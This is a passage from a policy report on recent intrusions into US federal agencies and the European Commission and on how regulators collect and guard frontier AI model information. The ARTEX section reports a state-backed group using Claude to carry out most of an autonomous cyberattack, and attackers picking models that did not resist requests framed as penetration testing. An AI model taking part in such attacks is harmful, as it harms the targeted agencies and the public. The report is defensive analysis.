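Patching alone did not get rid of the attackers, because they had stolen keys that a SharePoint server uses to check whether the data it receives is genuine. They could use these to return after the owner fixed the flaw, so customers had to replace the keys too. The hackers who read the Commerce Secretary's email in 2023 also used a stolen key, but theirs opened almost any mailbox in Microsoft's cloud, while a SharePoint key worked only against its owner's servers. An agency that runs its own servers is less exposed to a single failure at the supplier, but it has to patch them before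 hackers find them.

Microsoft blamed three groups based in China and described two of them as working for the Chinese state. The third had used ransomware, which is more typical of criminals. Microsoft's attribution is good evidence about the campaign as a whole but weaker evidence about the Energy Department breach, because the department did not say which group had entered its servers.

### The federal courts' filing system

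Lawyers in federal cases file documents through an electronic system, and the public can read most of them online. A judge can seal a document to hide it from the public, but courts traditionally kept sealed documents in the same system. These contain the names of informants and, in some commercial disputes, trade secrets. A company that sues a rival for stealing its source code may have to show the court what the code does. The rival may also file the company's secrets, because each side can obtain the other's documents before trial and submit them as evidence.

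The courts first announced a compromise of this system in January 2021, weeks after the discovery of the SolarWinds attack. They responded by requiring lawyers to deliver "highly sensitive" documents on paper or on a device such as a thumb drive, which court staff then stored on a stand-alone computer. The courts' administrative office expected that sealed filings in many civil cases would not qualify, so most trade secrets probably stayed in the online system.

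In July 2022 Jerrold Nadler, then chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, said that three hostile foreign actors had attacked the system in early 2020. He did not name them.

In August 2025, Politico reported a new intrusion, citing unnamed people who feared that it had exposed informants in several court districts. The administrative office acknowledged the next day that there had been "recent escalated cyberattacks of a sophisticated and persistent nature". It noted that some sealed filings contain proprietary information, but did not say what the intruders had read. Politico later reported that they had used flaws the courts had known about since the 2020 intrusion. If so, the courts, like OPM, had left known weaknesses in place for years.

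The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported evidence that Russia was at least partly responsible. The sources did not know which Russian organisation was involved. Some of the intruders' searches concerned criminal cases against people with Russian or Eastern European surnames. These searches fit a Russian interest, but they also suggest that the intruders wanted information about prosecutions rather than company secrets.

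After the 2025 intrusion, the administrative office said that courts were tightening access to sensitive documents. Several district courts told lawyers to file sealed documents on paper or by other means outside the online system, though the rules differed by court.

The 2021 rule protected the documents it covered from intruders in the online system, who cannot open a document that exists only on a stand-alone computer. But somebody had to decide in advance which documents were worth the trouble, and if Politico's sources were right, the names of some informants were still online four years later. A regulator that kept only its most sensitive AI files offline would have to make similar decisions, and it would be tempted to leave a file online whenever several officials needed to read it.

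### QTFY, a company that sells intrusions

On 26 August 2026, the Justice Department announced that it had seized internet domains used by QTFY, a Chinese hacking group that worked for a private company in Nanjing. The FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF) described the company in detail in a joint advisory published that day, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The company dates from 2018 and has dealings with units of China's Ministry of State Security. Its hackers include former soldiers, and they have bought and sold access to victims' networks.

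QScan, one of their main tools, searches the internet for machines with known weaknesses. A central server gives scanning tasks to rented computers, mostly outside China, and another server collects the results. QScan contains more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of particular flaws. On one day in 2024, it processed over two million tasks.

Some of the machines it finds are internet-connected devices in other people's homes and offices. QTFY infects them and adds them to its second tool, QTRouter, which passes a hacker's traffic through a chain of them. According to The Hacker News (2026), the traffic can then seem to come from near the victim.

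This weakens alerts for unusual logins, which might have exposed the hackers at the bank regulator. An intruder who appeared to connect from a house in the same city would be much harder to tell apart from an employee working at home.

### Which agencies QTFY entered

The Justice Department at first exaggerated how many agencies the hackers had entered. Its press release listed the Senate, the Federal Reserve, NASA and several departments as victims (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*). On 28 August the department changed "victims" to "targets". It told Reuters that "all were targeted but only some were compromised" (Vicens and Satter, 2026, *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese*).

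The Senate should not have been on the list of victims, because the joint advisory published the same day as the original release said the attempt there had failed. *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026), published before the correction, was right about the Senate but said that QTFY had intruded into the networks of the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve and NASA.

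The table combines the advisory with what Vicens and Satter reported from the FBI's affidavit, the sworn statement behind the seizures.

| Target | Date | What US officials say happened |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | May 2018 | Hackers scanned the network but failed to get in |
| Justice Department and Federal Reserve | August 2019 | Hackers used an exploit for a flaw in remote-access software; officials do not give the result |
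| NASA | August 2019 | Hackers used the same exploit; the FBI found that the attempt on NASA failed because of patching |
| Department of Health and Human Services | March 2020 | Hackers scanned the network but failed to get in |
| Three Energy Department laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and the Health Resources and Services Administration | September 2024 | Hackers got in through previously unknown flaws |
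| Senate | March 2026 | Hackers scanned the network but failed to get in |

The confirmed federal victims are therefore the three laboratories and two health agencies. There is no public evidence that QTFY got into the Justice Department or the Federal Reserve.

NASA could protect itself by patching, but the laboratories could not in September 2024, because the hackers used flaws in an Ivanti device that the manufacturer had not yet fixed. Eight months earlier, an intruder had reached the edge of CISA's chemical plant system through another Ivanti product. The advisory recommends isolating critical systems from devices at the edge of the network, so that an intruder who takes over such a device cannot go much further. Isolation is more useful than patching against unknown flaws, and CISA's intruder does not seem to have got beyond the Ivanti device.

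Officials have not named the three laboratories or said what the hackers took from them. They did say that QTFY copied data from over 300 organisations, including defence contractors and universities, in a May 2024 campaign. They may have said less about the laboratories because investigators found no theft there, or because the government did not want to discuss it.

The laboratories would attract a spy interested in company research because they work with businesses as well as for the government, and some test AI models. The National Institutes of Health receives research proposals that describe unpublished work. Lumen, a telecommunications company that helped the FBI track QTFY, told The Hacker News that the group liked to attack research communities because scientists collaborate so widely.

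### How firmly officials blame China

The attribution is strong. The US government named the company, identified several of its business partners and supported the seizures with a sworn affidavit. The FBI, NSA and CNMF say that technical details of the connections from China indicate that Chinese government personnel used QTRouter themselves. This ties the Chinese state to the tools more directly than similarities between malware could.

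But it does not show who ordered the intrusions into the laboratories, because the company had more than one customer and its hackers also did business for themselves. No court has tested the allegations at trial. The Chinese embassy said the United States uses cyber security to "smear or discredit China".

Kapko reported that the FBI had been investigating QTFY since at least 2019, five years before the group broke into the laboratories. A warning about an attacker helps an agency only if it describes something the agency can block, and in 2024 the hackers were using flaws that had no patch.

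The seizures stopped QScan and QTRouter because the hackers had written the domains into the software. But the seizures may not stop the group for long. It had already switched some servers to a new domain in December 2025 and could probably do so again. In February 2026 it used a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software against a state government, about fourteen months after the Treasury learned that hackers had reached its computers through the same supplier.

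### FinCEN, November 2026

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects reports that banks, casinos and other businesses must file under anti-money-laundering law. These include suspicious activity reports, in which a bank explains why it thinks a customer may be breaking the law. FinCEN also holds information on who really owns certain companies. A foreign intelligence service could use these files to check whether banks had reported its front companies, or to find business people with something to hide.

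On 24 November 2026, FinCEN announced "unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems" and said it had taken some systems offline. It did not say how the intruder got in, how long they stayed, which systems they reached or whether they took or altered any data (Otto, 2026, *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*).

*Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) reported that investigators had so far found no evidence of a breach of the databases that hold the banks' reports and the ownership records. The FBI and CISA were helping. But the finding was early, and the first public count of compromised Treasury computers in the 2024 intrusion had proved much too low.

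An intruder might also read reports without touching the main databases, for instance by intercepting them as banks send them. Help Net Security's *US agency tracking money laundering is latest casualty* (2026) inferred from FinCEN's order on late filings that the disruption had affected one of the channels banks use to send reports. Network Security Magazine's *U.S. Treasury's FinCEN Takes Some Systems Offline After Cyber Intrusion* (2026) added that automated filings had been failing since 18 November, six days before the announcement. FinCEN has not confirmed that the intrusion caused those failures. The agency may have taken the channel offline as a precaution, or the failures may be unrelated to the intrusion.

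FinCEN's order gave affected businesses until 30 December to file reports due on or after 18 November, and its telephone hotline stayed open for urgent ones. FinCEN could switch systems off because most reports could wait a few weeks and banks had another way to send the urgent ones. OPM's director had faced a harder choice in 2014, because retirees' payments depended on the insecure systems. A regulator that wanted the option of switching its systems off would need the legal power to extend its deadlines and a second channel for emergencies, such as a developer's report of a dangerous incident.

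By late November, nobody had claimed responsibility and the government had not blamed anyone. Greig noted that officials had accused Chinese groups of earlier intrusions at the Treasury. Those accusations are a reason for investigators to consider China, but they are not evidence about this intruder, who could be a criminal.

The same uncertainty applies to most of the other federal intrusions of 2026, so it would be wrong to count them all as state-backed. Together, Help Net Security and Greig list incidents at the FBI, the Pentagon, the federal bankruptcy courts and the departments of Agriculture, Transportation, Justice and Homeland Security. No public evidence ties these incidents to CISA's loss of staff, although having fewer experts would presumably make it harder to handle so many at once.

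### The intelligence agencies' open-source system

FinCEN made its announcement on the same day that The New York Times reported a breach at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Otto said the affected system was for analysing open-source intelligence, which is publicly available information such as news reports and social media posts.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence said there had been "no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems", according to IBTimes UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* (2026). An unnamed person told Reuters that the breach exposed unclassified information. The two accounts are compatible, because the office did not say in that statement whether unclassified data was exposed.

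A system full of public information can still reveal secrets if it records analysts' searches, because an intruder could learn from them which people and companies the agencies were interested in. Nobody has said whether the hackers saw such records, and it was unclear whether the breach was connected to the one at FinCEN.

Greig also cited reports by The New York Times and Nextgov that the hackers had allegedly used an AI-driven tool called ARTEX. The government had not publicly confirmed this by late November.

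### ARTEX and the speed of attacks

ARTEX is a program for penetration testing, in which an organisation lets someone try to break into its network to find the weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it for free in July 2026. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents then look for weak points, choose exploits and run the commands with little further human help.

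On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), hackers had been using it since at least August against governments, banks, semiconductor firms and others. The FBI said that ARTEX let people with little expertise run sophisticated attacks, and let small groups run several at once. It was especially good at finding systems that get less attention than an organisation's main ones, such as portals for partners and suppliers. A regulator's portal for company filings could easily be such a system.

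In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 targets, including government agencies. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work human hackers would normally have done. Claude sometimes made up passwords, and the hackers got into only a small number of targets.

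Anthropic could detect that campaign because the hackers were using its service, but ARTEX users can choose another model. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) reported that the FBI found they mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which did not noticeably resist requests presented as penetration testing. Stricter safeguards at American AI companies would therefore do little to stop them. The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but this did not help much because copies were still circulating, and researchers found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet in early November.

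Some evidence suggests that state-backed groups use ARTEX, but the reported results vary widely. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) says that a Chinese espionage group, called Vapor Panda by the security company CrowdStrike, used it to attack more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) also cites CrowdStrike but says that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. Either the two outlets were counting different things or one made a mistake. Most of the attacks may have failed if the first figure is right, but most succeeded if the second is.

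Reports also conflict about an October attack on customers of ConnectWise, which supplies backup software. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the attackers had gained access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but NDTV Profit called these attempted sign-ins. iAfrica supports NDTV Profit's version, reporting that Microsoft blamed a China-aligned group for the attempts and that the security firm Huntress had identified at least 162 successful ones.

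The FBI's most important figure for defenders is three hours, the time some intruders needed to get privileged access. Those were the fastest attacks, and the FBI did not say how long a typical one takes. Even CISA, which detected the intruder in its chemical plant system unusually quickly, took up to three days.

Speed matters more to a spy who wants a particular file than to one who wants to read an agency's email for a year. Model weights are very large, so copying them might take long enough for somebody to notice. But a vulnerability assessment of a developer's defences is short, so an intruder who had administrator access by midnight could copy it before staff arrived in the morning.

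ARTEX generates a lot of suspicious traffic, which defenders can exploit. It would set off alarms where a careful human intruder might go unnoticed. But an alarm is of little use if the agency has to hold a meeting before it can disconnect anything. The agency would have to let its software block suspicious accounts automatically, and accept that this would sometimes lock out an official who was only working late.

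## American proposals to collect frontier model information, 2023–2026

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-licensing agency that hackers had broken into in 2006, proposed a rule requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to file regular reports. The reports would have covered their plans, test results and defences against hackers. The bureau never adopted the rule. Since then, American officials have relied largely on voluntary testing agreements and a few state laws.

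### Who would have reported, and what

The proposal carried out part of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed in October 2023. As published in the Federal Register (2024), it applied to any American company that planned within the next six months to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations. It also applied to owners of large computing clusters, defined mainly as those that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training threshold in about 12 days. The bureau thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

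Every quarter, a company with such plans would email a notice to the bureau, which would reply with questions. The company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would have to cover what the company was training, how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers, who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them. They would also have to cover the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

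The last topic on the list covered any other information relevant to a model's safety or to national security. The lawyer Charlie Bullock emphasised in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024) that the bureau could also ask about matters outside the list. It could therefore have asked for source code, though the proposal did not mention it.

The listed topics did not include a copy of the weights, so an intruder would probably not have obtained a working model from the bureau, but might have found descriptions of the developers' defences. The bureau could not easily have avoided collecting these descriptions, because it wanted to know which models were secure enough for military equipment and other defence products.

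The Bureau of Industry and Security had already put similar questions to selected companies in a mandatory survey in January 2024, more than seven months before it asked the public how to store such information. Its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the survey a pilot.

### Legal protection without a plan for storage

The bureau promised to treat every answer as confidential under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president gather information from industry for the national defence. The act forbids officials to disclose such information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. Like the Trade Secrets Act, it restricts what officials may disclose but does not protect the information from hackers.

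The proposal contained almost nothing about the bureau's own computer security. The bureau acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and invited suggestions for collecting and storing it. It did not describe the network that would hold the reports, limit which staff could open them, set a date for deleting them, or promise to warn companies within a certain time if someone broke in.

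The only firm detail was that companies would email their quarterly notices. The bureau would have told them later how to send their detailed answers, perhaps by a safer method. Even a notice would show that a company was about to train a very large model, and roughly when, and hackers had read the Commerce Secretary's email the year before.

### The commenters who raised hacking

The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. The trade association SIIA and two research nonprofits, METR and MIRI, warned that outsiders might intercept the reports or gain unauthorised access to them.

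SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, cited "recent breaches affecting government-held information". It asked the bureau to keep the reports in an isolated environment, control who could open them and make them hard to copy out. It also objected to submitting reports by email. Companies often encrypt an attachment and send the password in a second message, but an intruder with access to the recipient's mailbox can read both.

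SIIA suggested that the bureau copy the portals through which CISA receives statements about software security. A portal is safer than a mailbox, but the intrusion into CISA's chemical plant system that January had shown that a portal is not enough. SIIA's request for isolated storage was therefore more important than its suggestion of a portal.

SIIA also came closest to objecting that the bureau would hold many companies' secrets in one place. It urged the bureau to collect only what it needed for national defence, partly because a large volume of data would be hard to use. It did not argue that the combined reports would attract intruders more than any one company's files would, but that is a reasonable worry.

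METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, supported the rule but wanted better protection for the notices. Its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) recommended end-to-end encryption, so that anyone who intercepted an email could not read it. The bureau could publish an encryption key for companies to use. METR also asked for strict access controls, secure hardware and software, and automatic defences against deceptive emails. These measures would have helped more than encryption against intruders like those at the Treasury in 2024, who read documents on officials' computers.

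METR also suggested that developers fill in a checklist of the security measures they had and had not adopted from each of RAND's five levels. This would have let the bureau compare companies easily. It would also have made the reports more dangerous to lose, because a thief would have had a list of every recommended defence that a company lacked, much like the vulnerability assessments in the chemical plant files.

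The most explicit warning about foreign states came from MIRI (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of AI systems that surpass human intelligence. It wrote that outsiders, "possibly nation-state level actors", might try to get the information. It proposed to sort the reports into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Secret training insights, the location of model weights, details of cyber security | Very few people, under the strongest protection |
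| Middle | Methods and results of dangerous-capability tests | Particular agencies and trusted partners |
| Lower | General information | Anyone, since disclosure would do little harm |

MIRI ranked cyber security details as more sensitive than test results. This ranking is reasonable because a thief who used those details to steal a model could test it himself. MIRI compared secret training insights to weapons designs, which are too sensitive to keep on an ordinary office network.

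MIRI rejected sensitivity as a reason for weak reporting and asked for much more than the bureau had proposed, including novel training techniques, unpublished breakthroughs, security incidents and near misses, and the rules on who could access the weights. It also wanted details of employees who had recently left, especially those who had known secrets. A foreign intelligence service could use such a list, as it could OPM's files, to choose people to approach. MIRI's plan would therefore have made a breach far more harmful unless the bureau could protect the highest tier.

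### The commenters who raised confidentiality

Other commenters asked the bureau to keep the reports safe without mentioning hackers. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, made the most detailed requests. It wanted the rule to set out the bureau's security procedures, limit the data it collected and let companies submit reports by a safer method than email. These measures would have helped protect the reports from spies, but CCIA presented them as a way to protect proprietary information and build trust with companies.

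The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) devoted one sentence to the subject, asking the bureau to keep the reports confidential, store them securely and exempt them from freedom-of-information requests. CCIA wanted the same exemption written into the rule. The exemption would have stopped competitors and journalists from obtaining the reports through such requests, but the Defense Production Act already barred officials from disclosing them, so it would probably have clarified the reports' legal protection more than it strengthened it.

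Two leading developers also commented. According to Bullock, Anthropic wanted the bureau to handle the information securely, while OpenAI asked it to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and to limit how it used the answers. Neither objected to compulsory reporting itself. This is some evidence that developers considered the risk tolerable, although both already shared some safety information with the government voluntarily and might not have wanted to seem less open than before.

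The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule and recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform. Its summary does not name a threat.

The trade associations wrote more about paperwork than about security. The bureau had estimated that the reports would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if 15 had to file. SIIA, CCIA and the Chamber thought the estimate was too low and asked for less frequent reports. None of the three pointed out that fewer reports would also give a thief less to steal. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* criticised the use of computing power to measure risk and noted that collaborative open-source projects might not know who "owned" a model, but did not discuss the security of the reports.

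### The case for reporting

Supporters of the rule thought the government could not prepare for dangerous models if it learned about them only when the companies chose to tell it. Developers had made voluntary promises to share safety information, but no one could enforce them. Bullock noted that the rule would have carried civil and criminal penalties. He also expected the bureau to get better at deciding what to ask and understanding the answers, which would help with any later regulation.

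Timing was another concern. Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI, cited press reports in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that a leading developer had given its safety team only nine days to test a new model. The team reviewed the model again after its release and judged it unsafe. Encode Justice calculated that with quarterly reporting, the bureau might not have learned of this for two and a half months. It wanted the bureau to be able to demand information around large training runs and before major releases.

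The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, argued in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Hamza Chaudhry, 2024) that summaries of red-team tests could hide the most important results. It gave the example of 100 biologists who test how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The model might be 10 per cent more helpful than other methods on average, but 20 per cent more helpful for ten of the biologists and no more helpful for another ten. A government that saw only the average would miss the ten most worrying results, even though a single attack could be catastrophic.

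Chaudhry therefore wanted companies to submit the raw test data, including what the testers typed and how the model replied. This would have let officials check a company's conclusions, but it would also have put the prompts that drew out dangerous answers on a government network. His comment did not discuss how the bureau should protect them. He did usefully suggest that a company unable to share raw data could report the range and distribution of its results instead. In his example, officials could see the ten worrying results in the distribution, but a thief could not learn from it how to reproduce them.

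The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that the Bureau of Industry and Security develop criteria for sharing important reports with other organisations that could act on them. As a more ambitious option, the institute suggested that the bureau become a clearing house that sorted the reports and passed them on. The institute also wanted the bureau to accept reports from companies' staff and third parties, and to request extra reports after a sudden breakthrough.

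An export-control bureau probably isn't the best judge of a biology test, so there is a strong argument for letting specialists elsewhere read the results. But each recipient may keep its own copy on its own network, and the report would be only as safe as the least secure of those networks. The foreign-investment committee has the same problem when it circulates a notice to its member agencies. Neither Chaudhry's comment nor the summary of the institute's response mentions hacking. Encode Justice discussed foreign actors only as a threat to developers, not to the bureau that would hold the developers' reports.

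Most of these proposals would have had the bureau hold more information or share it more widely. Their supporters may well have been right that the benefits justified the risk, but only MIRI asked for both a much larger collection and special protection for the most dangerous information in it.

### What became of the rule

The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. This removed the instruction behind the rule, and the bureau did not adopt it. The bureau may still hold the companies' answers to the 2024 survey.

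The legal argument for such a rule did not depend entirely on the order, because the bureau took its authority to demand the reports from section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, had objected that the act was for emergencies and should not support peacetime demands only loosely connected to defence production. Bullock replied that Congress had defined "national defense" broadly, and that presidents of both parties had used the act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. If he was right, a later president could order similar reports as long as Congress kept the relevant parts of the act in force.

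The Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. A new president can revoke an executive order on his first day, as Trump did, but he needs Congress to repeal a statute.

### What American governments can obtain now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced the first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under these agreements, the companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The announcement did not mention transferring model weights or explain how the institute would have to protect what it learned.

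Officials can test a model while the weights stay with the developer, which exposes much less than handing over a copy would. But the testers still produce their own records. If they find a way to make a model help with a cyberattack, for example, their notes may be as sensitive as the raw test data that Chaudhry wanted companies to submit.

In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce to test models for national security risks. Its members included the National Institutes of Health, the Energy Department and ten of the department's laboratories. The laboratories have scientists who can judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons would work, and they are used to handling classified information. However, QTFY had got into the National Institutes of Health and three Energy Department laboratories two months earlier. It is not publicly known whether those three were among the ten.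 Test records would be safer on the laboratories' classified networks than on their everyday office networks.

Under state laws, the government receives documents rather than models. New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and Illinois's SB 315 also provides for incident and safety reports.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, usually every three months. A spy who obtained these summaries could learn about a model that the developer had not yet released, though they are far less revealing than the weights or a full set of test records.

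The California law exempts both kinds of report from public records requests. It also requires the office to protect the reports on internal use from unauthorised access and to share them only with staff who need them. The office may pass incident reports to other state agencies and the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and cyber security.

The law requires the office to prevent unauthorised access, which is more than the Bureau of Industry and Security offered in its 2024 proposal, but it lets the office choose its precautions. A specific requirement would be easier to check, though it would not guarantee compliance. OPM, for example, neglected two-factor login even though it was required.

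## The European Commission: access to AI models and three intrusions in 2026

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand access to developers' AI models, while American officials mostly have to ask for it. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the EU's AI Act against model developers on 2 August 2026. In the same year, intruders got into the system that manages Commission staff's phones, the cloud account behind its public websites, and an online training platform. There is no public evidence that any of these systems held information about AI models.

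### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and include those behind chatbots and AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), all developers of these models must keep certain documents for the authorities. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as biological attacks and loss of control.

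*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request these documents and any other information it needs to check that a developer is obeying the Act. For the most advanced models, the documents can include risk assessments, incident records and descriptions of the developer's cyber security. The maximum fine for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

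Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying. The office may also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate risks to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. In either case, the Commission can request access to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, or by other technical means, including source code.

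### How far access can go

The Commission set out the details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Each decision to request access must specify the technical means, the components and the deadline. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it can extend to everything the developer's employees can access.

The table lists the main forms of access in the regulation. The other two columns are a judgement about what each form of access would offer an evaluator, or an intruder who took over the evaluator's account.

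| Form of access | What an evaluator could do | What an intruder could gain |
|---|---|---|
| API | Question the model and record its answers | Use of the model while the account works, but no copy |
| Source code | Check how the developer built the model and its safeguards | A copy of the code |
| Model weights | Run and alter the model independently | A working copy, if the weights can leave the developer's machines |
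| Hosting infrastructure | Check how the developer runs and guards the model | A possible route to the weights |
| Inspecting and modifying the system's state | Watch and change what happens inside the system as it answers | Use of the model, possibly with its safeguards off |

The regulation leaves open whether access to weights means that the Commission receives a copy or that its evaluators work on the developer's machines. The choice matters more to the risk of theft than anything else in the regulation, because a copy in Brussels would give a foreign state a second place to steal the model from.

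The Commission may also require a developer to switch off any logs that could track the Commission's evaluators, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. This power makes sense because a developer that could read the test questions might adjust the model to pass. But a developer also needs logs to notice a stranger using an evaluator's account. The State Department detected the hackers who had stolen Microsoft's key only because it had a log of mailbox access. If a thief used an evaluator's password while the developer's logs were off, the Commission might be the only one able to notice, and the regulation does not expressly require it to keep its own logs.

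### Who may do the evaluating

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It may choose them from the scientific panel, from a standing list or through public procurement. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has information security protocols or can use someone else's. It may end the appointment if the expert fails to protect business secrets adequately. However, the regulation sets no minimum standard for the protocols and does not require experts to work on the Commission's or the developer's computers. An expert at a university might therefore keep test records on the university's network. The Chinese hacking group QTFY copied data from universities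 and other organisations in 2024.

Developers can object to an expert who does not meet the Act's criteria. A developer worried about theft would benefit from asking early where the expert plans to store their notes.

### The duty to protect what the Commission receives

Article 78 of the AI Act sets the main confidentiality duties. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need to assess risks and exercise their powers. They must protect the data with adequate and effective cybersecurity measures, and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. The July regulation applies the same duties to independent experts.

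Article 78 is much better than the American proposal of 2024, which had no plan for storage and no date for deletion. A duty to delete old files would also have limited the loss at the Office of Personnel Management. But Article 78 does not specify which security measures are adequate, so a developer cannot easily tell in advance whether the Commission meets the standard.

The Commission could also have reasons to keep a file for years. It can fine a developer up to five years after an offence, and each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. An official who expected a case might reasonably think he would still need a developer's security report in 2031, though he could reduce the risk by moving it offline.

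Most of the regulation's other safeguards concern disclosure to competitors. If the Commission brings a case against a developer, the developer may see the evidence, which could include another company's secrets. The Commission removes those secrets from the developer's copy and normally shows the full documents only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who must promise not to pass them on. It can require these advisers to read the documents at its premises, but it can also send the documents electronically, which may leave further copies on the advisers' networks.

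Companies normally have to send their documents digitally, with an electronic signature. The signature shows who sent a document and that nobody has altered it, but it does not hide the contents. The Commission accepts registered post only if digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult, and hand delivery only if the same is true of post. Since 2021, American courts have instead required their most sensitive filings to be delivered physically.

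Developers must use a platform called EU SEND to submit documents about their legal obligations. The European Commission says in its guidance that the platform ensures the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of what they send. It is presumably safer than email but, like the American portal for foreign-investment filings, it cannot protect a report once an official has downloaded it.

### The requests of August 2026

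The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq's date of 29 August must be wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

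Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology and security, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protected their models and the buildings and machines housing them. She was particularly interested in how developers stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers gave to outside testers, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of released models. It sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies.

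Virkkunen did not name the recipients of the security questions. She said they included developers of some of the most advanced models, but that the Commission did not question every developer because it had already been talking closely with some of them.

The requests were binding, although each was titled "Simple request for information". In some other investigations under the Act, companies have no duty to answer a "simple" request. Article 91 makes no such exception for general-purpose models, and requires the developer to supply what the Commission asks for. Euractiv reported that a company that did not answer would get a second request before it risked a fine.

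The power to compel answers probably made a difference. In March, before the Commission had that power, an official complained that larger developers hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). They also hesitated to share a summary of training data that the Act requires them to publish, so fear of hackers cannot have been their only reason.

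The answers to the August questions are likely to resemble the American chemical plants' security files, and would be about as useful to a thief. Nobody has published the answers or the deadline for them, but the AI Office probably had at least some answers by late October.

### January: the staff's phones

On 30 January 2026 the Commission found traces of an attack on the central system it uses to manage staff mobile devices. SecurityWeek's *Data Breaches* page relayed a statement that the Commission had cleaned the system within nine hours and had found no compromised phones. The intruder may have obtained some employees' names and phone numbers.

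Nine hours is fast, but the Commission counted from when it discovered the intrusion. It did not disclose when the intruder got in, so how long the intruder went undetected is unknown.

It also did not identify how the intruder got in. The Stack pointed out that Ivanti, whose products feature in two of the American cases, had warned of two critical flaws in its phone-management software the day before. INCIBE, Spain's cyber security institute, also described these flaws as a possible explanation in *Rapid detection following intrusion into the European Commission's mobile infrastructure*. The timing fits, but neither source had evidence that the intruder used them.

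A list of names and phone numbers has little value in itself. It would mainly help someone call an official while pretending to be from the IT department.

### March: the account behind Europa.eu

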